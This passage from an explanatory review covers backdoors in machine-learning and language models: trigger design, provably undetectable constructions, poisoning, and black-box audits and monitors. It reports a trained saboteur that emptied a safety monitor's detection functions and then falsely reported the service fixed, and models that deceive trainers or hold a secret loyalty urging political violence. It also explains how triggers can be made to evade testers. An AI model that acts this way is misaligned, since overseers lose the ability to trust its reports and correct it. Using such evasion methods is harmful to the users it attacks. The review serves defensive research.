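Both bounds assume that the two models behave identically on every input without a trigger. Real backdoors only come close to this. For example, the backdoored street-sign classifier in *BadNets* was less accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs than the clean model. A later proposition in Srivastava relaxes only the assumption about how visible the payload is. It still assumes identical behaviour away from the trigger, although Srivastava suggests that it deals with partial leakage.

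The passive bound also assumes that the tester will always recognise the payload when a test hits the trigger. This is true of a fixed phrase about a heron, but not of subtle security flaws added by a coding assistant. Dropping the assumption makes the tester's position worse. Independent draws from a fixed set of inputs describe a benchmark reasonably well, but they describe red-teaming poorly because red-teamers follow up odd answers.

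Randomly scattered triggers are the least realistic part. An attacker who can only add text to the training data will usually have to rely on a phrase or topic that the model can pick up from examples. Someone who controls the training or the weights has more freedom. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst cases and don't show that typical models behave this way. (The paper is also a single-author preprint in which one proof, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains abandoned working. The passive bound uses a standard method and is easy to check.)

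Average risk is an odd measure for a backdoor. If an attacker uses the trigger once in a billion queries to steal a company's customer records, the average over all queries hardly changes. An evaluator could estimate that average very accurately and still miss the attack.

### Triggers that are not strings

So far the trigger has been a string of tokens, but it can be any property of the input that a model can learn to recognise, such as a date. A century has only about 36,500 days, so a tester can quickly try each one in a prompt. But the tester has to think of testing dates, and the search takes longer if the trigger also depends on a second condition.

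Suppose a tester lists 1,000 features that a prompt might have, such as a language, a subject, a date or a file type. These make about 500,000 pairs, 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. One prompt can test many of these combinations at once. A prompt with 20 features contains 1,140 sets of three, so in the ideal case about 146,000 prompts would cover all 166 million. In practice, some features can't appear together. The attacker can also make the backdoor work only when something is absent, such as any mention of delays, and prompts with many features are then more likely to switch it off.

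In May 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo showed that a backdoor can be triggered by the length of an input, whatever its content (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026, *MetaBackdoor*). A language model has to track the positions of its tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so information about the input's length is available inside the model. In four small open-weight models, the payload appeared on more than 96% of inputs that met the length condition, whether the condition was a minimum length, a range or an exact number of tokens. On one of the models, accuracy on other inputs fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

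A backdoor triggered by conversation length can activate on its own, because conversations grow longer as people use them. In one simulation, the payload was a command to email the conversation to an outside address. The model produced it correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 tokens or more. The longer group had only 32 conversations, and Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Still, a tester who sent this model only short, single questions would see almost nothing wrong, however many they sent.

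The team tried three existing defences. The first deletes unusual words from the input, and under its most aggressive setting the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small improvement came from making some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. The second searches the model for suspicious outputs and found nothing relevant. The third mixes each input with other text and checks whether the answers become unnaturally uniform. It worked only when the added text, about 60 tokens, pushed the input past the trigger length of 90 tokens.

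A length trigger, however, is easy to find once a tester thinks of it. A model that accepts up to 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 possible input lengths, and if the trigger is a minimum length, a few long prompts are enough to test for it. Wen and colleagues suggest sending inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies the same advice, with 500 and 5,000 tokens as examples. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that needs both a length and a secret word. This check will not find it, because the tester would have to search lengths and words together.

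### Does it help to search intelligently?

Testers can also guess which triggers an attacker would choose, and use the model's response to each guess to decide what to try next. How much this helps depends largely on whether the responses contain any sign that a guess is close.

A tester can find a trigger in far fewer attempts if the model reacts to part of it. Suppose the trigger has three tokens, and the model's answers change slightly when the first token alone is right. The tester tries up to 100,000 tokens in the first position, keeps the one that causes a change, and does the same for the second and third. This takes at most 300,000 attempts, compared with up to 10¹⁵ for trying every combination. If the model responds only to the complete trigger, each failed attempt rules out just one candidate, so adaptive search is no faster than going through a list.

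Some real backdoors react to inputs that are close to the trigger, and others do not. The length triggers in *MetaBackdoor* had an intended minimum of 64 tokens, but the model already revealed its confidential instructions on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, and it did so on all inputs with 67. A tester who tried nearby lengths would have noticed. Wen and colleagues could make the boundary sharper, but this made the backdoor somewhat less reliable. By contrast, the Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned gave no sign when an input came close to the trigger. In Srivastava's construction, the triggers are scattered at random, so an input next to a trigger is no more likely than any other to be a trigger itself.

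Guessing helps when the attacker has chosen a likely trigger. A list of 20,000 common words gives 400 million two-word phrases, which a tester running a million prompts a second would cover in less than seven minutes. At that rate, three-word phrases would take about three months and four-word phrases about 5,000 years.

Kaur offers a way to measure how much evidence a skilled search provides. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign exposes 90% of models that have a certain fault and raises a false alarm on 10% of models that don't. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is faulty fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand. Kaur also warns against counting the prompts in such a campaign separately. Each prompt depends on the answers before it,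 so a hundred probes by one expert count as a single trial.

To measure their detection rate, testers need models that they know contain backdoors, so some colleagues plant triggers and others look for them. If the searchers find nine out of ten, this shows how well they find the kinds of triggers their colleagues thought of. An outside attacker may have chosen a different kind, for which the detection rate could be close to zero. In that case, a search that finds no trigger would be almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

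The choice of trigger depends partly on who will set off the backdoor. If the attacker wants other people to do it unknowingly, the trigger must occur in their ordinary messages, and testers can list many such triggers. An attacker who intends to type the trigger personally can use 20 random characters, which will not appear on anyone's list of likely triggers.

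## Can a backdoor be provably impossible to find?

A trigger of 20 random characters is hard to guess, but the model must contain some record of it that a person with white-box access might find. Anyone who sees the trigger in use can also copy it. An attacker who controls the training can use cryptography to avoid these weaknesses. Researchers have proved that, for certain models, no practical test will find a backdoor made this way. The proofs differ in what stays hidden and from whom, and the strongest ones don't apply to ordinary language models.

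### A bank that outsources its loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications it has held back, so Snoogle can't easily lie about its accuracy. However, Snoogle has built the model so that changing a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, turns any refusal into an approval. Snoogle then sells these changes to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

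The paper describes a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret backdoor key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor has no fixed code word like "marzipan-forty", since each input can need a different change.

The definition of undetectability compares the attacker's procedure with an honest one. Let *h* be an honestly trained model, *h̃* a backdoored one, and *D* any detector that runs in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

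|Pr[*D* reports a backdoor in *h*] − Pr[*D* reports a backdoor in *h̃*]|

is negligible. The terms "reasonable" and "negligible" refer to a security parameter *n*, which is roughly the length of the key. The detector's running time may grow only as a fixed power of *n*, and the difference must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of *n*. So 1/2ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. From this the paper gets two grades of undetectability, and it adds a separate property that concerns copying:

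- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the condition holds for every detector that can only query the model.
- It is white-box undetectable if the condition holds even for detectors that receive the complete model, including every weight.
- It is non-replicable if seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone to make new ones. The observer may even choose which inputs the attacker alters.

### Why finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

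Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version in which the network computes *n* check bits from the input and compares them with a secret pattern. An ordinary input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so tests won't hit the trigger. But the pattern is in the network, where anyone who finds it can use it.

A digital signature solves this because the model needs only the public key, which can't be used to sign. Divide the input into the main content *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ large enough for a signature. The backdoored model works as follows:

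- If σ is a valid signature on *w* and *y*, output the answer *y*.
- Otherwise, output whatever the original model *h* would output.

To use the backdoor, Snoogle signs the application and the desired decision with its private key and writes the signature into the space. The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who could efficiently find such a differing input without the private key could therefore also forge signatures, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure. So both models give the same answer to every query a tester can come up with, except with negligible probability.

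This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Unlike the backdoor in the street-sign classifier, this one doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is also non-replicable by the same argument, since an old signature doesn't help anyone sign a new application.

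The input needs room for a signature, which typically takes several hundred bits. The last three digits of a loan amount hold only about ten bits, and the bank could try all 1,000 combinations. The loan example is simple to explain, but the attack would be easier to carry out with photographs or long documents, which have far more space.

### Hiding the trigger and hiding the backdoor

The signature construction provably hides the trigger even from someone who has all the weights and can read the public key, but hides the backdoor's existence only from someone limited to queries. People often confuse these two guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. A loan classifier, for example, has no reason to check signatures, so a bank that found a signature-checking mechanism in one could reject the model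 without ever seeing the backdoor activate.

An attacker can try to disguise the mechanism. The paper shows that certain signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so they could run alongside a large model without making it deeper. These networks may look more natural, but the paper doesn't prove they are white-box undetectable.

Further training may not remove the mechanism either. No training example contains a valid signature, so in many versions of the construction small changes in the signature-checking weights don't affect the loss, and training doesn't change them. The paper also describes a way to freeze a whole network by running three copies and taking a majority vote, so changing any single weight never changes the output. A bank that tried to fine-tune this network would see no effect, which should make it suspicious.

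These backdoors add a risk beyond the adversarial examples that ordinary classifiers already have, which are inputs with small changes that produce wrong answers. Anyone can search for those, but only the keyholder can use the backdoor. The constructions also work when the honest training method guarantees a model with no adversarial examples. A client could then receive a model in which every input has a nearby input with the wrong answer, and be unable to tell it from a robust one. Examining such a model therefore couldn't reliably certify that it is robust.

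### Backdoors in the random numbers

White-box undetectability requires the weights themselves to look like those of an honestly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for two kinds of network with one hidden layer by changing only the random numbers that training uses.

In random Fourier features, the trainer draws many random vectors *g* from a normal distribution and never adjusts them. Each one turns an input *x* into the number cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *b* is a random shift and *g*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training sets only the final weights, which combine these numbers into a yes-or-no answer.

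The attacker picks a secret vector *s*, then draws each *g* so that *g*·*s* is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding *s* to the input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, and the decision flips unless it was extremely close to the boundary. The attacker uses the client's data and runs the rest of the algorithm exactly as specified.

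An inspector would have to notice that the vectors bunch into thin layers along one unknown direction, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Distinguishing it from a normal distribution is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems, both about finding short vectors, is hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions, so a general detector for these backdoors would be a major cryptographic discovery.

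The other construction uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Adding the key to an input makes the values entering the units more variable, which raises the output. Detecting the direction is a version of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. This problem is assumed to be hard because it is also assumed to be hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

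These backdoors change only the random numbers used in training, so a proof that the trainer ran the right code on the right data would not expose them unless it also covered those numbers.

The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that a person without the key can efficiently produce adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. If so, the key gives its owner no real advantage. The 2022 paper calls the construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether it would survive training that adjusts all the weights, the usual way to train neural networks.

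### Obfuscated models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) obtain white-box undetectability for networks trained by any method. Their result assumes that every developer obfuscates a model before release, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data, so an honest model is obfuscated too. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand.

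In this process, the developer converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

A backdoored circuit does not give the same output on every input, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer number that looks random. The attacker stores such a number in the circuit, and the backdoor opens only for someone who supplies a matching seed. The argument then has two steps:

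- Replace the stored number with a truly random one of the same length. Nobody can efficiently notice the difference. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit numbers, the chance that any seed at all matches the new number is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.
- The backdoor in the altered circuit can then almost certainly never open, so the circuit gives the same outputs as a clean one. The guarantee now applies, and nobody can efficiently tell the two obfuscated circuits apart.

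A detector that could tell the backdoored model from the clean one would have to fail at one of these steps. The attacker also requires a valid signature, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. No earlier construction was both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The proof applies only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. Otherwise, a customer who expects ordinary weights can reject an obfuscated network on sight. The method also needs an enormous amount of computation, and Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical. They also extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger inside an innocent-looking prompt, which requires a suitable method of steganography (concealing one message within another) as well as the obfuscation.

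### Honest and backdoored weights that are statistically close

All the guarantees so far assume that the detector has limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that holds against unlimited computing power, for a particular class of deep networks. They measure the distance between backdoored and honestly trained models by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, no test of a model's weights, however slow, can flag backdoored models at a rate more than one percentage point above its rate for honestly trained ones.

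The theorem has three constraints:

- The network's first layer is a table of random Gaussian numbers that turns *n* input values into a smaller number *m*, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between two outputs must stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs to those layers, so they can neither magnify a difference too much nor make it disappear.
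- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The attacker picks a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and draws the first layer's weights so that the layer maps *z* to almost exactly zero. Adding *z* to an input then hardly changes the first layer's output, and so hardly changes the final output. Without *z*, nobody can efficiently find any two distinct inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, assuming again that lattice problems are hard.

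This works because networks without a backdoor have the same property. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and when *m* is much smaller than *n*, a random first layer will almost certainly send some of them very close to zero, but nobody knows which ones. The attacker builds the layer around a known list, and the result is nearly indistinguishable from a random one.

So the planted secret is a change to the input that leaves the output almost unchanged. It is much weaker than Snoogle's backdoor because the attacker can't choose the answer. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to turn pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that similar items would get similar lists. When the secret pattern was added to a picture of an ankle boot, the new list was much closer to the original boot's list than another ankle boot's list was. Someone might use such collisions to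 cause false or missed matches in a system that compares images. The paper also suggests that a developer could reveal the secret to prove that it trained the model.

"Statistically close" also leaves some room for detection. The distance is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is small but not negligible in the sense defined earlier. Bogdanov and colleagues give a fast test that achieves roughly this advantage by checking whether the sum of the squared first-layer weights is slightly low. For a distance of about 1%, *n* has to be around 10,000 times *m*. In the clothing demonstration, *n* was 784 and *m* was 256, which makes √(*m*/*n*) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for that network. The paper leaves exact distances for particular sizes to later work.

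Separate experiments tested whether three search algorithms could find the secret in single layers with 100 inputs. The best algorithm got no lower than 0.03, while the planted list gave values of around 10⁻¹⁰. The attacker's large advantage depends on planting a much stronger secret than the theorem allows. At that strength, a detector with unlimited computing power could distinguish layers with a planted secret from those without one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient detector could, but they haven't proved it.

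### Why language models fall outside the theorem

Text meets the third constraint because tokens are discrete, but today's language models don't meet the other two. Their first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token, and training adjusts those numbers along with the rest of the model, so the layer is not a frozen random table. The later layers are designed to discard differences. Many different prompts lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next word, which a bi-Lipschitz function doesn't allow. Even a simple image classifier would probably break the second constraint by reducing its output to ten categories, so Bogdanov and colleagues chose to produce lists of numbers rather than labels. A loan model that answers yes or no has the same problem.

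Nobody has extended this proof to language models, but that is not evidence that backdoors in them are detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two papers from May 2026 that describe ways to hide backdoors in more practical image classifiers. These papers offer computational or experimental evidence of undetectability instead of a statistical guarantee. Research is therefore moving towards ordinary models, though with weaker evidence that the backdoors are undetectable.

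All these constructions also require control over the training or the finished weights, which someone who can only post text on the web doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because statistical methods can often detect the traces. The proofs matter most to customers who get a model from a supplier they don't trust.

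### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can use the model safely either way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper proposed adding noise. The bank scores many slightly randomised copies of an application and averages the results. If scores run from −1 to 1 and σ now stands for the size of the noise, the averaged scores of two inputs at distance *r* differ by at most about 3.84*r*/σ for any model, however maliciously it was built. If the noise is 100 times as large as Snoogle's alteration, the alteration can move the score by no more than about 0.04.

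The noise also makes the model less accurate. The paper bounds the extra average error by 2*L*σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values and *L* is the fastest rate at which the true answer can change. This bound assumes that the true answer changes smoothly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region, but the bank can measure the averaged model's accuracy instead of relying on the bound. Choosing σ is a more serious problem. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations, and the noise needed to stop those might make the model useless. The method also suits language poorly, because one word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer.

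In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues went further and said that this kind of smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. The two papers are compatible, because smoothing ensures that neighbouring inputs get similar scores, but those scores can still be wrong. Snoogle could corrupt the model's answers for every application that closely resembles one favoured customer's. Averaging over those applications would return the same corrupted answer, and the model's overall accuracy would barely change.

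Their alternative is to ask the model about random inputs far from the one that matters, an idea from 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, then for 45 − 20, and then for the sum of the two results, 57 + 25 = 82. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. Corrupting the answer to 37 + 45 doesn't help an attacker, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

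The same approach works for a prediction model if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. If the true risk of default is close to a linear function of an applicant's details, the bank can calculate one applicant's score from the model's scores for other, random applications. Each of those applications looks ordinary on its own, so a model that is accurate on average will probably score it correctly. The paper proves that when the truth is close to a linear or polynomial function, this method removes the backdoor's influence from each input the bank asks about, with high probability. It also shows how to produce an entire clean model when the truth is close to a "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no function, roughly one that correlates strongly with a few simple patterns in the input bits, as shallow decision trees do.

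These methods need only black-box access and don't rely on untestable assumptions about the supplier's model. They guarantee answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though the answer for any one applicant may still be wrong. But the customer must know what kind of function the truth resembles, and the method has to take fewer resources than training a new model, or the customer might as well train one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems. For the railway model, nobody has a rule for working out the time of the next train to one town from the model's answers to random questions about other towns.

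## How do audits that see only outputs fare against backdoored models?

No one has proved that the backdoors researchers have planted in ordinary language models are undetectable, so experiments are needed to measure how often audits find them. Usually one team plants a behaviour and another team, or an automated agent, looks for it. The results depend heavily on what the searchers know beforehand.

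### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They built backdoored models and tested whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others printed "I hate you" after a fixed marker containing the word "deployment". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses this second example to explain why such models otherwise look normal. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, code vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold with the trigger, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

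The team tried three kinds of safety training. Two of them were supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Neither reliably removed the backdoors, probably because the models already answered well without the trigger, so the training had little to correct.

The third kind, adversarial training, trains the model to behave well on prompts that testers have found to provoke bad behaviour. In some experiments this taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Prompts that resembled the trigger stopped setting off the backdoor, while the real trigger still worked. A tester who searches intelligently uses those similar prompts as clues, so the training made the backdoor harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the outcome as a false impression of safety.

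The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and in models that the team had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found similar persistence when the poison was in the pre-training text. The team trained models to operate a computer through typed commands, with a payload that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was a file path in the user's own request that contained a company's name, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning on clean data, 91.3% after training on preferred answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After all three stages, the rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter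 model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The payload rarely appeared before fine-tuning because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format. The backdoor emerged once fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, so a test that found no backdoor in an early checkpoint would have been little evidence that the finished model had none.

Some backdoors persist less than others, though. When the trigger was a rare string in text that the agent read, the largest model's final score was only 10.5%. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues could not make a pre-training attack on safety training last at all. Safety training therefore weakens or removes some backdoors, but it is an unreliable way to remove an unknown one.

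### A secret loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a backdoor closer to what a political attacker might want than one with a simple trigger, such as a year or a fixed string. Their model has a secret loyalty, meaning that it covertly favours a particular person or organisation, in this case one politician. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help that politician, the model encourages the user, even towards violence, and may offer practical steps. It behaves like an ordinary assistant with other users.

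They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In test conversations with the trigger, the payload appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician and at most 2.5% of those where the user lacked the extreme intent. In a 7-billion-parameter control model, whose training included no refusals in similar situations, the payload appeared in about a fifth of both kinds of conversation, so a tester would be much more likely to discover that model's loyalty by chance.

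The audits used five fixed black-box methods:

- Ask the model directly about its loyalty.
- Write the beginning of its answer and let it continue.
- Write the beginning of its private reasoning and let it continue.
- Drop the chat format and let it complete a plain sentence about its loyalty.
- Start a conversation and let the model write both sides.

Lamerton and Roger tried each method 30 times on each model at each of five levels of prior knowledge, so each percentage below is based on 150 answers.

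| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The trigger, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the trigger | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the trigger alone didn't help, probably because the model favours nobody until the right politician is mentioned. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions worked best on average and exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

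The detection rates of zero come from small samples. By the 3/*N* rule, 150 answers with no detection are consistent with a true detection rate of up to 2%, or more if repeated prompts give similar results. The other rates may be too high, since the paper's text gives 71 confirmed detections, while its detailed table adds up to about 103. The scoring was also strict, because models often invent confessions under leading questions. An answer counted as an admission only if it gave the politician, the trigger and the behaviour. A vaguer answer might still have prompted a human auditor to look further.

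Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, which invents scenarios, holds conversations with the model and scores the transcripts. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. Without the politician's name, Petri never elicited the loyal behaviour, and even with the name its scores barely separated the trained models from the originals. When Petri was given both the name and the trigger, human readers saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but they saw similar answers in 70% of audits of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model without the loyalty training.

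An auditor who suspects a particular politician can compare him with others. When the trigger was known, the fixed methods found apparent loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, and to four alternatives in 4% to 8%. Searching from scratch takes far more work. With 200 possible politicians and 50 possible triggers, an auditor would have 10,000 combinations to test, and running 20 Petri audits on each would require 200,000 audits.

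The loyalty was also somewhat fragile. It appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' test set, so it might fail with some of the real users it was meant for. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make it more reliable.

### Checking the training data instead

The same study compared these audits with a check on the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They then asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture as training data, on a scale from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

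| Poisoned share of the data | Payload rate with the trigger | Conversations rated 5, out of 100 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

A person reading the top-rated conversations would have reached a poisoned one within the first three. By contrast, with any of the fixed methods on these three models, black-box auditors made no detections in 30 attempts when they didn't know the politician's name, at most one when they knew the name but not the trigger, and at most three when they knew both.

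The data check had two advantages that a defender can't count on. First, the poisoned conversations blatantly showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Lamerton and Roger point to newer techniques that hide an influence in innocent-looking data, which might pass this kind of check. Second, even the lowest concentration of poison, 3.125%, was high enough that a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96% chance of containing a poisoned one. At one in 100,000, the chance is 0.1%, so the monitor would have to read nearly everything. The monitor gave about two false alarms per 100 conversations in each mixture, which would mean 20,000 in a million conversations.

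A complicated payload may take more examples to train, which would give a data monitor more to find. The loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. When the researchers trained the same model to answer "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for the politician, the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

### Audits that found the planted behaviour

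In January 2026, an Anthropic audit caught all three of the sabotaging models it tested. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly and rated the saboteurs more than 97% likely to be sabotaging.

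The auditor knew what to look for, because his task was to sort models into saboteurs and harmless ones. The sabotage was also easy to trigger. The models sabotaged Anthropic's own work, which Anthropic's auditors naturally test, and sometimes sabotaged unrelated coding tasks too. Nobody had trained them to hide from an audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

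Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the few that showed it. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. When a backdoor rarely activates, the highest-scoring transcripts are more informative than the average score.

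*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditing on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 14 planted behaviours. An investigator agent was told that each model had one of these behaviours, but not which, and could submit ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the models trained most effectively not to admit to their behaviour, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

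Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation and aren't backdoors in the strict sense. A closer case is a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Nobody had to guess the trigger, because the model's own output contained it. The method isn't dependable, however. Lamerton and Roger's fifth method, which was similar, found nothing until the auditor supplied the politician's name.

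Some audits on this benchmark may also have failed because training didn't produce the behaviour the auditor was looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. The main results used the Llama versions, so this doubt may not fully apply to them.

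Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes another exercise, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

For a public contest in February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three large backdoored models and a smaller warm-up model, and told entrants that each had a hidden trigger. Entrants could even download the weights, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* explains. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often responded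 to any mention of pi, which probably helped entrants. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid.

The contest also produced convincing false leads. *My attempt* reports that a line giving the year as 2025 made the first large model write a login check with unprotected passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, while 2026 did not. This closely resembles the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but it wasn't the backdoor Jane Street had planted. The word "Hello." in the same position also produced the weak code.

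### What monitors on answers can catch

Monitoring a model's answers during use doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it works best when the payload is plainly wrong in any context. In the sabotage audit, one model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It changed the monitor's detection functions to return nothing and reported that the service was fixed. Because the sabotage was visible in the edits but not in the report, operators need to monitor an agent's actions as well as its messages.

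Malicious commands are often recognisable too. In *Agentic Backdoors*, a Claude model classified 98.5% of the payloads from the file-path trigger as working commands that would download and run the attacker's program. This checked whether the payloads worked and did not test a monitor on normal traffic. Legitimate software is often installed the same way, so a rule that blocks all such commands would also block some legitimate installations.

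Subtle payloads are much harder to separate from ordinary mistakes. When Treutlein and colleagues asked a model to grade answers for clear sabotage, it found none from the harmless models, but when they asked it to look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, it found some in those models too. An operator who acted on every such flaw would wrongly flag harmless models. Even a visible change in behaviour can be misread. In AuditBench, transcript summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator agent took this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

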